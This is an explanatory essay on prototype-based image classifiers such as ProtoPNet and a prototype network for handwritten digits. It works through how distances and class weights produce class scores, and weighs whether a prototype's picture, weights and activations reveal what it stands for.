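# What class weights and activations show about the meaning of prototypes in prototype-based classifiers

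## How a prototype network turns distances into class scores

A prototype-based classifier is a machine-learning model that classifies an input by comparing it with learned reference points called prototypes. Given an image of a handwritten digit, for example, the model measures the image's distance to each prototype and uses those distances to compute a score for each digit from 0 to 9. It then predicts the digit with the highest score.

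Prototype-based classification is older than the current generation of neural networks. In learning vector quantization, a long-standing family of such methods, a prototype for images is itself an image, and an input takes the class of the nearest prototype. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, count these models as interpretable because a person can inspect the prototypes, understand the distance formula and follow the rule. The models are less accurate than deep neural networks, so researchers moved the prototypes inside neural networks, which improved accuracy by comparing internal vectors instead of raw pixels. But nobody can inspect an internal vector directly, and most of these networks use a table of learned weights instead of the nearest-prototype rule.

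People build prototype networks mostly to make a classifier's decisions explainable. An ordinary deep classifier returns a label computed from millions of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A prototype network also returns a table of weights linking each prototype to each class, and prototypes that its designers can display as pictures. The designers of the best-known networks treat the weights, together with the numbers the prototypes produce on an image, as evidence of what each prototype stands for. Critics answer that these same numbers show only what a prototype does in the decision, which may not match what it looks like.

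### From an image to class scores

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017; presented at the AAAI conference in 2018) describes an early version of that arithmetic. Its main example is MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits.

The computation starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into a shorter list of numbers. An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels, so the encoder turns 784 numbers into 40. Those 40 numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 40-dimensional space, called the latent space. If a handwritten 1 is shifted a few pixels to the right, it barely overlaps with the original, so the two images look very different when compared pixel by pixel. A trained encoder can place them close together in the latent space because they show the same digit.

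A prototype is a vector of 40 numbers in the same latent space. Training adjusts it along with the rest of the network, under extra penalties that keep prototypes near encoded training images. Li and colleagues used 15 prototypes for the ten digits. For each prototype, the network computes the squared Euclidean distance to the encoded image, which is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. This distance is the prototype's activation, so in this model a small activation means a close match, the reverse of what the word suggests.

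Next comes the table of class weights, the matrix W. It has K rows, one for each class, and m columns, one for each prototype, so the digit network has 10 times 15, or 150, weights. To get the score of class k, the network multiplies every activation by the matching weight in row k and adds up the products:

score(k) = W(k,1)·d₁² + W(k,2)·d₂² + … + W(k,m)·dₘ²

Each product in this sum is one prototype's contribution to one class score for one image. The sum has no constant term, so the contributions add up to the full class score, often called a logit.

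The last step, softmax, converts the K scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all K results, so the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The classes keep the same ranking. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 103 and 101.

The network also contains a decoder, a second neural network that maps latent vectors back to images. Li and colleagues pass each prototype through the decoder to obtain a picture of it. The network does not use the decoder to compute class scores from an image. A prototype's picture and its effect on the scores both depend on the prototype's 40 numbers, but the network computes them separately.

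In the simplest case, there is exactly one prototype per class, and W is minus the identity matrix, with −1 between each prototype and its own class and 0 everywhere else. The score of class k is then −dₖ², so the class with the nearest prototype scores highest. This is nearest-prototype classification, the rule used in learning vector quantization, and its weights carry no information because the designer chose them. Li and colleagues mention this case but learn W during training, since one typically does not know beforehand how many prototypes each class needs, and every prototype then contributes to the score of every class.

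When training sets the weights, the network may predict a class other than that of the nearest prototype. Saralajew and colleagues regard this as a drawback for interpretability, because a large weight can give a less similar prototype more influence than a more similar one. For example, suppose an image lies at squared distance 0.9 from a prototype of class 0 and 1.0 from a prototype of class 1. If the first prototype has weight −10 for class 0, the second has weight −5 for class 1, and the other weights are 0, then class 0 scores −9 and class 1 scores −5. The network predicts class 1, although the image is closer to the prototype of class 0.

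### Why a strongly negative weight marks affinity

For example, a network might have two classes, 0 and 1, and two prototypes. Prototype A looks like a 0 when decoded, and prototype B looks like a 1. Class 0 has weights of −10 on A and +1 on B, and class 1 has weights of +1 on A and −10 on B. An input image has squared distances of 0.1 from A and 2.0 from B.

| | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Class score |
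|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | −10 × 0.1 = −1.0 | +1 × 2.0 = +2.0 | 1.0 |
| Class 1 | +1 × 0.1 = +0.1 | −10 × 2.0 = −20.0 | −19.9 |

The gap between the scores is 20.9, and softmax turns that into a probability of less than one in a billion for class 1.

The −10 means that closeness to A raises the score for class 0, though someone used to other classifiers might read it as a sign that A counts against that class. The weight multiplies a distance, so the class 0 score falls by 10 for every unit of distance between the image and A. Moving the image closer to A by 0.1, with its distance to B unchanged, raises the class 0 score by 1.0 and lowers the class 1 score by 0.1. With raw distances, then, the most negative weight in a prototype's column marks the class whose score rises most as the image gets closer to the prototype.

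The trained digit network follows this pattern for 14 of its 15 prototypes. Li and colleagues print all 150 weights, and the most negative weight for each of these 14 prototypes, between −8.78 and −25.66, belongs to the digit that the decoded picture resembles. The exception is one of the three prototypes that look like a 2. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) also uses raw distances, and reverses the sign of W before converting each prototype's weights into percentages across the classes. For prototype A, that conversion would give class 0 more than 99.99 percent.

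With raw distances, a prototype that matches an image perfectly contributes zero to every class score, whatever the weights are. If an image sits exactly on A, its distance to A is 0, so A contributes −10 × 0 to class 0 and +1 × 0 to class 1. If the squared distance between A and B is 2.0, the image scores 2.0 for class 0 and −20.0 for class 1, entirely because of B. Removing A from the network would change neither score. Prototype A matters for images of the *other* digit. For an image that sits exactly on B, A subtracts 20 from the class 0 score and adds 2 to the class 1 score, and without A the two classes would tie at 0.

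The same thing happens in the published network. Li and colleagues list the 15 distances for one test image of a 6, which the network assigns to class 6 with a probability of 99.99 percent. The three prototypes that look like a 6 are the nearest, at 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41. Multiplying the printed distances by the printed weights gives class 6 a score of about 24.3. The three 6s contribute about −9.2 to that score, and the twelve prototypes that look like other digits contribute about +33.6. Class 0 has the second-highest score, about 10.2. It would have scored higher than class 6 if the prototype that looks like a 0, at a distance of 0.70, had not lowered its score by 18 points. Li and colleagues similarly explain that some dissimilar prototype lowers the score of each wrong class, which leaves the right class with the highest score.

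So a ranking of prototypes by their contribution to class 6 would put the three 6s at the bottom. "The network chose 6 because the image is close to these 6s" is still defensible, but only as a comparison. If the image had been further from those prototypes, with the other distances unchanged, class 6 would have scored lower, which the contributions alone do not show.

### Patches and similarity scores in ProtoPNet

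*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced ProtoPNet, which changed both what the network compares and what number a prototype passes on. In this part-prototype network, prototypes correspond to pieces of an image, such as a bird's head, whereas the earlier model compared whole images.

ProtoPNet's encoder keeps a rough map of the image. A bird photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 7 by 7 latent patches, each a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers depending on the version. A prototype has the size of one patch. Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes, which makes 2,000. The network computes the squared distance d² between a prototype and each of the 49 patches and converts every distance into a similarity:

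similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when the distance is zero. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) describes this as protection against numerical overflow. The prototype's activation is the largest of the 49 similarities. The location of the best-matching patch doesn't affect the class scores, but designers use the full map of similarities to highlight a region of the image for the user.

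With ε at 0.0001, to pick a convenient value, the two kinds of activation compare as follows.

| Squared distance d² | Activation as raw distance | Activation as ProtoPNet similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.22 |

At a perfect match, the fraction is 1/ε, or 10,000, and its logarithm is 9.21, the highest similarity this ε allows. As the distance grows, the 1 and the ε matter less, so the fraction approaches 1 and the similarity approaches 0. The curve is steep close to the prototype and nearly flat far from it. Chen and colleagues report that on a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, a prototype of that species' head reached a similarity of 3.954, while a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow head reached 1.447. According to the formula, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

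The network then multiplies the activations by a matrix of class weights, sums the products into class scores with no constant term, and applies softmax to get probabilities. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a red-bellied woodpecker, the head prototype has an activation of 6.499 and the wing prototype 4.392. Each activation is multiplied by its class weight and added to the score for that species.

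The sign convention is now reversed. A ProtoPNet activation grows as the match improves, so a class gains from closeness when its weight is positive. *Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual pattern as a weight of around 1 for the class a prototype is typical of and a weight below 0 for the rest. For the image in the two-digit example, this formula turns the squared distances of 0.1 and 2.0 into activations of 2.40 and 0.41. With a weight of 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for the other, class 0 scores 2.40 and class 1 scores 0.41, which gives probabilities of about 88 and 12 percent. Prototype A, the closest match, now makes the largest contribution, as a reader would expect.

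A weight of −10 therefore marks strong affinity in Li and colleagues' network and strong opposition in ProtoPNet, so a reader who doesn't know which kind of activation the weights multiply can get every association backwards. A contribution of zero also means different things in the two networks. With raw distances, it can come from a perfect match. In ProtoPNet, a perfect match produces the largest possible activation, and a contribution near zero means either that no patch came close to the prototype or that the weight itself is near zero.

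Later networks have mostly kept ProtoPNet's convention that closer matches get higher activations, but have changed the formula. ProtoTree, which sends its activations through a decision tree instead of a weighted sum, uses e^(−d²), according to *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023). This gives 1 for a perfect match and about 0.02 at a squared distance of 4. In ProtoPool, the activation is the highest similarity on the map minus the average, so a prototype that is moderately similar to every patch scores low. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, explain this as a way to make prototypes more local.

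Many other designs use cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues found that using an angular similarity in the original ProtoPNet made training much less sensitive to the choice of settings. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so an activation can in principle be negative, in which case a positive weight lowers the class score. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) still uses a weighted sum, with no constant term and with every weight constrained to be zero or above.

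### Three senses of what a prototype means

With the arithmetic in view, "what this prototype means" turns out to cover at least three separate things.

One way to assign a class to a prototype is by how it looks. Li and colleagues decode the prototype into an image, and a person judges which class it resembles. They call this the prototype's visual class. ProtoPNet has no decoder, so it replaces each learned prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training image of the same class, a step called projection, and shows the corresponding part of that image.

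A prototype's class role is the class that its weights favour, relative to the other classes, when an input is close to it. In the two-digit example, the class role of A is class 0, which we can tell from the weights and the sign convention without seeing a picture. The comparison with other classes matters because softmax depends only on the differences between class scores. If a prototype had a weight of −10 for both class 0 and class 1, it would favour neither over the other.

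A prototype may also be said to stand for a named concept, a human category such as "the digit 0" or "red beak". Chen and colleagues make this kind of claim when they write that a high activation means the image contains a patch with "a similar concept to what the j-th prototype represents". *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) also does so when it treats the activation after training as a sign of whether a particular object part is present in the image. If a prototype stands for "red beak", its activation should be high on red beaks in general and low on red berries, and a photograph of one red beak cannot establish that. A large weight for the class "cardinal" cannot establish it either, since a prototype that reacts to anything red could carry the same weight.

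A prototype's decoded image, class weights and activations often agree. For example, a prototype may look like a 0, favour class 0 and lie close only to images of 0s. But the computation does not guarantee this. García-Cuesta and colleagues trained a network to separate 0s from all other digits and obtained a prototype that decodes to a clear 0, but its weights, converted to percentages, give 66 percent to "other". The decoded image can also fail to match the activations. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that there is a "semantic gap" between similarity in latent space, which the network computes, and similarity in the input space, where people look at images.

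A prototype's class role is a pattern in the class weights, so the weights are enough to determine it. Someone with the whole weight matrix W and the activations for any number of images could tell that closeness to prototype A favours class 0. The dispute is over whether they could also conclude that A looks like a 0, or that A stands for "the digit 0".

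## The case that weights and activations reveal what a prototype stands for

Researchers who think that weights and activations reveal what a prototype stands for start from a general argument about explanation. Cynthia Rudin, who co-wrote the papers on both the digit network and ProtoPNet, makes this argument most fully in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to training an opaque network, fitting a second model to imitate its outputs, and calling the second model an explanation. The imitation cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the network 90 percent of the time, it is wrong the other 10 percent, and users cannot tell which explanations are wrong.

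An explanation can also match a model's outputs without showing how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, proprietary software that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the predictions of one that does not take race as an input.

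A prototype network doesn't need a second model to approximate its reasoning afterwards, because the similarities and weights that a user reads are the numbers that produce the class score. Li and colleagues describe their explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes", and Rudin calls ProtoPNet's prototypes and weighted similarities "the actual computations of the model". The same research group still holds this view. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) write that users can examine the prototypes to check whether a model has learned undesirable concepts.

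This claim is correct for the last step of the network but does not extend to the encoder, which is as opaque as in any deep network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems, says that a person may not understand how the network gets from an image to its features, but may still be able to check by eye that it has extracted a particular concept. So the argument from computation covers the weighted sum, but someone has to look at images to establish what each term means.

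The explanation that a user sees also leaves out much of the computation. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented network that has five prototypes for two kinds of penguin. In one image, the "royal beak" prototype has the highest activation, 8, and the network chooses royal penguin by 115 points to 47. In a second image, that prototype again has the highest activation, 8, but two emperor-penguin prototypes have activations of 6 and 7, up from 1 and 3 in the first, and the network chooses emperor penguin by 137 to 115. A display of only the most active prototype would give the same reason for both answers.

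Soria and colleagues then counted how many of a trained ProtoPNet's most active prototypes an explanation must list before their activation values guarantee the predicted class. The average was about 9 for handwritten digits, 25 for car models and 239 for bird species, while the usual display shows ten. For birds, the claim that "the explanation is the computation" is true of the full set of 2,000 activations and 400,000 weights, which is too many for a person to read.

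### The weight table of the digit network

The digit network is small enough to inspect in full. Li and colleagues trained it on 55,000 images, and it classified 99.22 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly. Two similar networks without a prototype layer reached 99.24 and 99.23 percent, so the prototypes reduced accuracy very little on this easy task.

The table below summarizes the 150 weights. For each prototype, it lists the digit that the decoded picture resembles, the weight for that digit, and the most negative weight for any other digit. As before, the class with the most negative weight gains most when an input is close to the prototype.

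| Decoded picture | Weight for that digit | Most negative weight for another digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25.66 | −1.77 (for 9) |
| 1 | −24.16 | −0.09 (for 4) |
| 2 | −13.31 | −0.69 (for 3) |
| 2 | −8.78 | −5.63 (for 1) |
| 2 | −2.69 | −4.82 (for 7) |
| 3 | −13.64 | −1.49 (for 9) |
| 3 | −12.00 | −3.14 (for 5) |
| 4 | −21.75 | −1.27 (for 7) |
| 5 | −17.53 | −2.27 (for 8) |
| 6 | −11.20 | −3.29 (for 5) |
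| 6 | −11.12 | −5.52 (for 0) |
| 6 | −10.56 | −1.28 (for 1) |
| 7 | −22.36 | −1.22 (for 0) |
| 8 | −20.45 | −2.34 (for 9) |
| 9 | −18.10 | −1.05 (for 4) |

The weight matches the picture in 14 of the 15 rows, usually by a wide margin, which is the best single piece of evidence for the view. If weights and pictures were unrelated, only one or two matches would be expected. A person can judge the pictures without seeing the weights, so the pattern could have failed to appear. However, this evidence comes from one network trained on one simple dataset.

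Li and colleagues go further and say that the strengths of the weights show which prototypes are more representative of which class. The table gives less support to that claim. Digits with a single prototype have weights between −17.53 and −25.66, while the three prototypes for 6 have weights of about −11 each, though they look no less like their digit. More likely, the three share the role that a single prototype has for the digit 0, in which case the size of a weight depends partly on how many prototypes a class has.

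### The prototype that looks like a 2 and favours 7

The one prototype that breaks the pattern looks like a 2 but supports class 7 most strongly. Its weights are −4.82 for class 7, −4.14 for class 8 and −2.69 for class 2, so when an image moves one unit closer to it, the score for class 7 rises about two points more than the score for class 2.

Li and colleagues suggest that the three classes share this prototype. They add that the picture supports this, because the 2 would look like a 7 if its tail were hidden, and like an 8 if a line joined its upper-left and lower-right ends.

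The claim that 7, 8 and 2 share the exceptional prototype partly restates the weights, since closeness to it does raise the scores of those classes. But the claim also needs a rule for when a class counts as sharing a prototype. Li and colleagues give none, so it is unclear what weights would have counted against the claim. Another prototype that looks like a 2 has a weight of −5.63 for class 1. That is more negative than any of the exceptional prototype's weights. It is also 64 percent of the strongest weight in its row, while the −2.69 that admits class 2 to the group of three is 56 percent of the strongest in its own. By either measure, classes 1 and 2 should share that other prototype, but Li and colleagues single out only the exceptional one. The exceptional prototype also has a weight of +4.95 for class 9, so moving an image one unit closer to it raises the score for class 7 by 9.77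 points relative to class 9. The weights therefore fit a prototype that separates 7s from 9s at least as well as one shared by 7, 8 and 2.

The rest of the interpretation concerns the picture, and it is hard to see what would have counted against it. Li and colleagues knew which classes they had to account for. Hiding one stroke or adding another can turn a 2 into several digits, and if the weights had favoured 3, the curved top that a 2 shares with a 3 would have explained that equally well.

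In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticise this habit in other branches of the field. They argue that researchers rely too much on intuitions about individual examples, and should use those intuitions to form hypotheses that an experiment could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) also argues that people can reliably correct a claim about a network only if the claim can in principle be disproved.

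The claim about the shared prototype could be put in that form. If 2s, 7s and 8s share the prototype, images of those digits should on average lie closer to it than images of 4s or 9s. Anyone with the trained network could measure this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends controls such as shuffled labels. Here, an experimenter could shuffle the ten digit labels on the row and ask people to explain the result from the picture. If they explained the shuffled rows just as convincingly, the plausibility of the original explanation would be very weak evidence that it is correct.

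One odd row out of fifteen does not overturn the pattern in the others, and high accuracy does not seem to require such a row. In *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness*, Tucker and Shah (2022) removed the learned weight table, gave each digit two prototypes, and computed the probabilities directly from the distances. Accuracy again averaged 99.22 percent over five training runs.

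### Why training should make look and role agree

The defenders also have a reason to expect the pattern. Li and colleagues train the digit network to reduce a sum of four costs: the classification error, the decoder's error in reconstructing images, and two further terms, R1 and R2. If f(x) is the encoded version of training image x, and p is a prototype, then

R1 = the average, over all prototypes p, of the squared distance from p to the nearest f(x)

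R2 = the average, over all training images x, of the squared distance from f(x) to the nearest p

R1 keeps every prototype close to some real image. Nearby latent vectors should decode to similar pictures, so the prototype should decode to something that looks real. R2 keeps every image close to some prototype, which spreads the prototypes over the data.

Li and colleagues tested the two terms on computer-rendered cars. Each car appears at 11 angles, from −75 to 75 degrees, and the network classifies each image by angle using 11 prototypes. With both terms, the prototypes decode to recognisable cars, all in the same average colour, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that colour does not matter for the task. Without R1, the decoded prototypes do not look like real images, whether or not R2 is present. When only R2 is removed, some prototypes are similar to each other and the set no longer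 represents the full range of images.

R1 largely determines whether a prototype decodes to a readable picture. But neither term contains class labels or weights, so any link between a prototype's picture and its weights has to come from the classification error. If the images around a prototype are mostly 0s, the prototype decodes to a 0, and the network makes fewer mistakes when closeness to that prototype favours class 0. This is a good reason to expect the picture and weights to agree in most rows, but it doesn't guarantee agreement in every row. The classification error depends on all 15 prototypes together, so the other 14 can compensate for one whose weights don't match its picture.

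ProtoPNet's training does use the labels. Chen and colleagues assign each prototype to a class in advance and add two costs of their own:

cluster cost = the average, over training images, of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of its own class

separation cost = minus the average, over training images, of the smallest squared distance between any patch of the image and any prototype of another class

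Lowering the first pulls at least one patch of every sparrow photograph towards a sparrow prototype, while lowering the second pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other species.

During this stage, Chen and colleagues fix the class weights at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class. If a cardinal prototype responds to anything red, photographs of other red birds will activate it, which raises the separation cost and lowers the score of the correct species. Training therefore favours features that are typical of one class and absent from the rest. In a last stage, they freeze the encoder and prototypes and adjust only the weights, with a penalty that pushes the −0.5 weights towards 0, so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it is not species B".

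Class weights are better evidence of what a prototype stands for when they are learned than when the prototype's class is chosen in advance. The digit network learned its weights in training, so their agreement with the pictures is an empirical finding. ProtoPNet assigns each prototype to a class first and then trains it to fit that class, so a weight near 1 for that class mostly reflects the assignment.

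### What projection guarantees

After the first stage of training, projection turns each prototype into a real latent patch. Chen and colleagues prefer projection to the earlier model's decoder, which fails to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs.

Moving the prototypes changes the activations, and so might change the predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage for an image that the network classified correctly beforehand. It assumes that:

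- the patch of the image nearest to each prototype is the same before and after the move
- each prototype moves only a short way compared with its distance from that patch, with the limit set by a number δ between 0 and 1, and the prototypes of the correct class start at a distance of at most √(1 − δ) from their patches
- every class has the same number of prototypes, m
- the weights are 1 for a prototype's own class and 0 for all others.

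Under these conditions, the score of the correct class falls by at most

Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and the score of any other class rises by at most Δ. If the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ, the prediction stays the same.

The product inside the logarithm lies between 2 and 2.25 for every allowed δ. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is therefore between 6.9 and 8.1, and the guarantee requires a lead of at least 13.9 points. After softmax, a lead of that size makes the top class about a million times as probable as the runner-up, so the theorem applies only to very confident predictions. The condition on the weights is also not met exactly in practice. In the first round of training, projection happens while the weights for other classes are still −0.5, and the last stage brings them only approximately to 0.

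Within those limits, the theorem shows that using real patches as prototypes need not change the network's predictions. It doesn't establish what the patches mean, because it concerns only distances, weights and scores. It would hold whether the prototypes responded to beaks or to compression artefacts.

### From a high activation to a concept

Chen and colleagues infer "a similar concept" from a high activation in two steps. A high activation means that some latent patch of the image is very close to the prototype, and this "in turn means" that the concept is present. The first step follows from the similarity formula, but the second doesn't follow from any formula. Getting from this inference to a full account of what a prototype stands for requires three premises.

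The case depends partly on the picture being faithful to the prototype. The evidence for this is good in the digit network. The decoder reproduces training images with an average squared error of 4.22 summed over 784 pixels, or a typical error of about 0.07 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and R1 keeps the prototypes near such images. In ProtoPNet, the latent vector is certainly that of a real patch, but someone still has to choose which pixels to show. Chen and colleagues enlarge the coarse grid of similarities to the photograph's size and draw the smallest rectangle around the top 5 percent of values. The picture is faithful only if the pixels in that rectangle are the ones that shaped the vector.

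The second premise is that image patches close together in latent space also look alike. Chen and colleagues support it by looking up the patches nearest to a prototype. For one prototype these are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another they are all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They report that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same concept, and that when the patches come from a mixture of classes, they usually show background, so the network can drop those prototypes. They did not try to measure how often this holds because, they explain, the standard collection of labelled visual concepts may lack the ones a bird classifier uses. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues dispute this premise when they speak of a semantic gap.

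Finally, the case requires that the weights be the right place to read a prototype's role. The 14 matching rows support this. But the odd 2, like García-Cuesta and colleagues' prototype that decodes to a 0 and favours "other", shows that a role read from the weights need not match the picture. Donnelly and colleagues raise a different difficulty. They kept the encoder and prototypes of a ProtoPNet fixed and searched for other sets of weights that perform about equally well. When they required a bird classifier to do without prototype 414, the weight on prototype 415 roughly doubled, although the two prototypes are fairly different. Prototype 415's latent vector and picture had not changed, so its new weight came from the loss of prototype 414.

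## The case that a prototype's look and its role can differ

In Li and colleagues' digit network, one of the fifteen prototypes looks like one digit, but its weights favour another. García-Cuesta and colleagues argue in a September 2025 paper that such mismatches may be built into prototype networks. Their main example is a network that sorts handwritten digits into two classes, zeros and all other digits. One of its prototypes looks like a zero, but its weights favour the other class.

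### Four layers of prototypes

García-Cuesta and colleagues stack four layers of prototypes, where the digit network has one. The first layer works as before, with 20 prototypes. A small neural network then compresses the 20 distances into a new latent vector of 10 numbers, which the second layer compares with its own prototypes. The process repeats for the third and fourth layers. Only the distances to the fourth layer's prototypes go into the weighted sum that gives the class scores.

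A prototype in the second layer or deeper therefore stands for a pattern of distances, and turning it into a picture takes several steps. For each layer, a decoder estimates the distances to the previous layer's prototypes. An algorithm then searches for a point at those distances, much as a GPS receiver finds its position from its distances to satellites. If no point fits exactly, the algorithm takes the best approximation. At the first layer, an ordinary image decoder produces the picture.

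In the first experiment, this network classified 98.05 percent of the MNIST test images correctly, about one percentage point less than the single-layer network of Li and colleagues. The first-layer prototypes decode to clear digits, the second-layer prototypes to rough outlines, and the third- and fourth-layer prototypes to pictures that are almost indistinguishable. The last layer's distances are still enough to classify nearly every image, but a reader could not guess from the pictures what any of its prototypes does.

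### A score for how sharply the weights single out a class

With the pictures so uninformative, García-Cuesta and colleagues turned to the weights and devised a score for them, the normalized negative entropy. They compute it as follows:

1. Take one prototype's weights, one for each of the K classes, and reverse their signs, because with raw distances the most negative weight marks the favoured class.
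2. Apply softmax to turn the results into shares p₁ to p_K.
3. Compute the Shannon entropy of the shares, H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K). This is 0 if one class has the whole share and log K if all classes have equal shares.
4. Compute 1 − H / log K, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.
5. Average the result over all prototypes.

The ten-digit network scored 0.26, which is what a prototype would score if it gave 54 percent to one digit and about 5 percent to each of the other nine. García-Cuesta and colleagues take this score as a sign that the classifier has kept a "coherent and class-specific internal representation", which seems to overstate the result. The same formula gives about 0.97 for the 150 weights that Li and colleagues print.

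Part of that gap may come from the scale of the weights. García-Cuesta and colleagues checked their score on two extreme matrices and report a value of 1 for the identity matrix, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. That value is correct only if the identity matrix is the output of the softmax. If it is the weight matrix W and there are ten classes, steps 1 and 2 turn each row into ten nearly equal shares, and the score is about 0.01.

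Setting the weight matrix to minus the identity gives the nearest-prototype rule, with exactly one prototype for each class. This matrix scores only about 0.03, because softmax gives a prototype's own class 23 percent and every other class 8.5 percent. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the score to 0.998, but the network still predicts the class of the nearest prototype for every image. A low score can therefore mean that the weights are small, and the scores of two networks are hard to compare unless their weights and distances are on similar scales.

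### Trained and random prototypes give similar results

In the second experiment, García-Cuesta and colleagues copied the fourth-layer prototypes into a new network with a single prototype layer. They froze the copied vectors and trained only the encoder, the decoder and the class weights. The shallow network was about as accurate as the deep one, and its weights scored 0.18.

To test whether the deep network had stored something useful in its prototypes, they repeated the training with prototype vectors filled with random numbers, also frozen. Against their expectation, the network again reached comparable accuracy, and the random vectors decoded to sharp pictures. They conclude that a prototype's raw numbers carry little meaning by themselves, and that the meaning comes from the encoder, the decoder, and the prototypes' positions relative to one another.

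The control is the most informative part of the experiment, though the paper doesn't report its accuracy or how many random sets were tried. Random vectors can suffice because the encoder can arrange the images around whatever points it is given. The same 40 or 15 numbers could decode to a 3 in one network and a 7 in another, so what a prototype looks like depends on the encoder and decoder.

There is a precedent in a different kind of network. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (2020) describes a method for training image encoders without labels, using prototypes to help the encoder match different views of the same image. Accuracy was 73.9 percent with learned prototypes and 73.1 percent with fixed random ones. This is not a problem for that method, because its prototypes don't need to serve as explanations.

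Replacing prototypes with random ones changes several things at once, including the distances and angles between them. *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?* (2026), a study of object recognition, separates these effects with a control. Besides testing five random sets of prototypes, it shuffles the real prototypes among the classes so that no class keeps its own. Shuffling leaves the distances and angles within the set unchanged, so any loss of accuracy after retraining must come from the changed class assignments. García-Cuesta and colleagues did not run such a control, so their result does not show how much of the network's performance depends on the arrangement of the prototypes.

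The second experiment also produced a first mismatch, in which one of the 15 copied prototypes looks like an 8 or a 9 but has weights that favour 0. This example is hard to check. In the published reviews of the paper by García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, an anonymous reviewer complained that it was unclear which picture belonged to which row of weights, and that the match became plausible only after inspecting the values. Readers who need the weights to identify a picture cannot use that picture as an independent check on the weights. The published version adds numbering to the caption.

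### A clear 0 whose weights favour "other"

In the third experiment, García-Cuesta and colleagues combined all the zeros in the MNIST training set with an equal number of other digits, then split the images 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets. They trained a four-layer network with only four prototypes in its last layer. It classified 99.48 percent of the test images correctly, but two of the four prototypes decoded to images with no recognizable shape. The score for the weights was 0.14, the same as for a prototype whose shares are split 72 to 28 between the two classes.

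They then copied the four prototypes into a single-layer network and froze them, as before. Accuracy rose to 99.83 percent. They took this as evidence that a well-structured set of prototypes makes learning more efficient, but the evidence is weak. MNIST has about 5,900 zeros for training, so the test set here holds roughly 1,200 images, and the improvement is about four images. They had also said this experiment would use random frozen prototypes, but the networks they describe use trained ones, so no control shows whether the structure of the prototypes made any difference.

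The paper's key example is the shallow network's fourth prototype. It decodes to a clear 0, yet its weights, after the sign change and softmax, are 66 percent for "other" and 34 percent for 0. García-Cuesta and colleagues found that the twelve test images closest to this prototype in latent space are all well-formed zeros, and that the network classifies them all correctly.

The nearest images show that the prototype lies among zeros, so the decoder has not produced a misleading picture of a prototype that lies among other digits. The picture and the activations are both consistent with reading the prototype as a zero, and only the weights conflict with that reading.

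It is easy to misread the 66 percent as the probability that an image near the prototype gets the label "other", but the network labels those images 0. The percentage describes a difference between two weights. Softmax produces a split of 66 to 34 when the two inputs differ by log(0.66 / 0.34), or about 0.66, so the prototype's weight for "other" is 0.66 lower than its weight for 0. Its contribution to the lead of "other" over 0 is therefore

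−0.66 · d²

where d² is the squared distance to the prototype. If d² falls by 1, with the image's other distances unchanged, the lead of "other" grows by 0.66 points and the odds of "other" nearly double. In the comparative sense used so far, then, the prototype's class role is "other", and it conflicts with its visual class.

### Whether the prototype drives the decision

García-Cuesta and colleagues go further. They describe the prototype as a possible decoy that shows a convincing picture while "driving predictions for an unexpected class", and say that the decisive signal for "other" is anchored in a visually perfect zero. The formula does not support this. A squared distance is never negative, so the contribution to the lead of "other" is at most zero. With some invented distances, it looks like this:

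| Image | Squared distance from the prototype | Contribution to the lead of "other" over 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A zero identical to the prototype | 0 | 0 |
| Another zero | 0.1 | −0.07 |
| A 7 | 3 | −2.0 |

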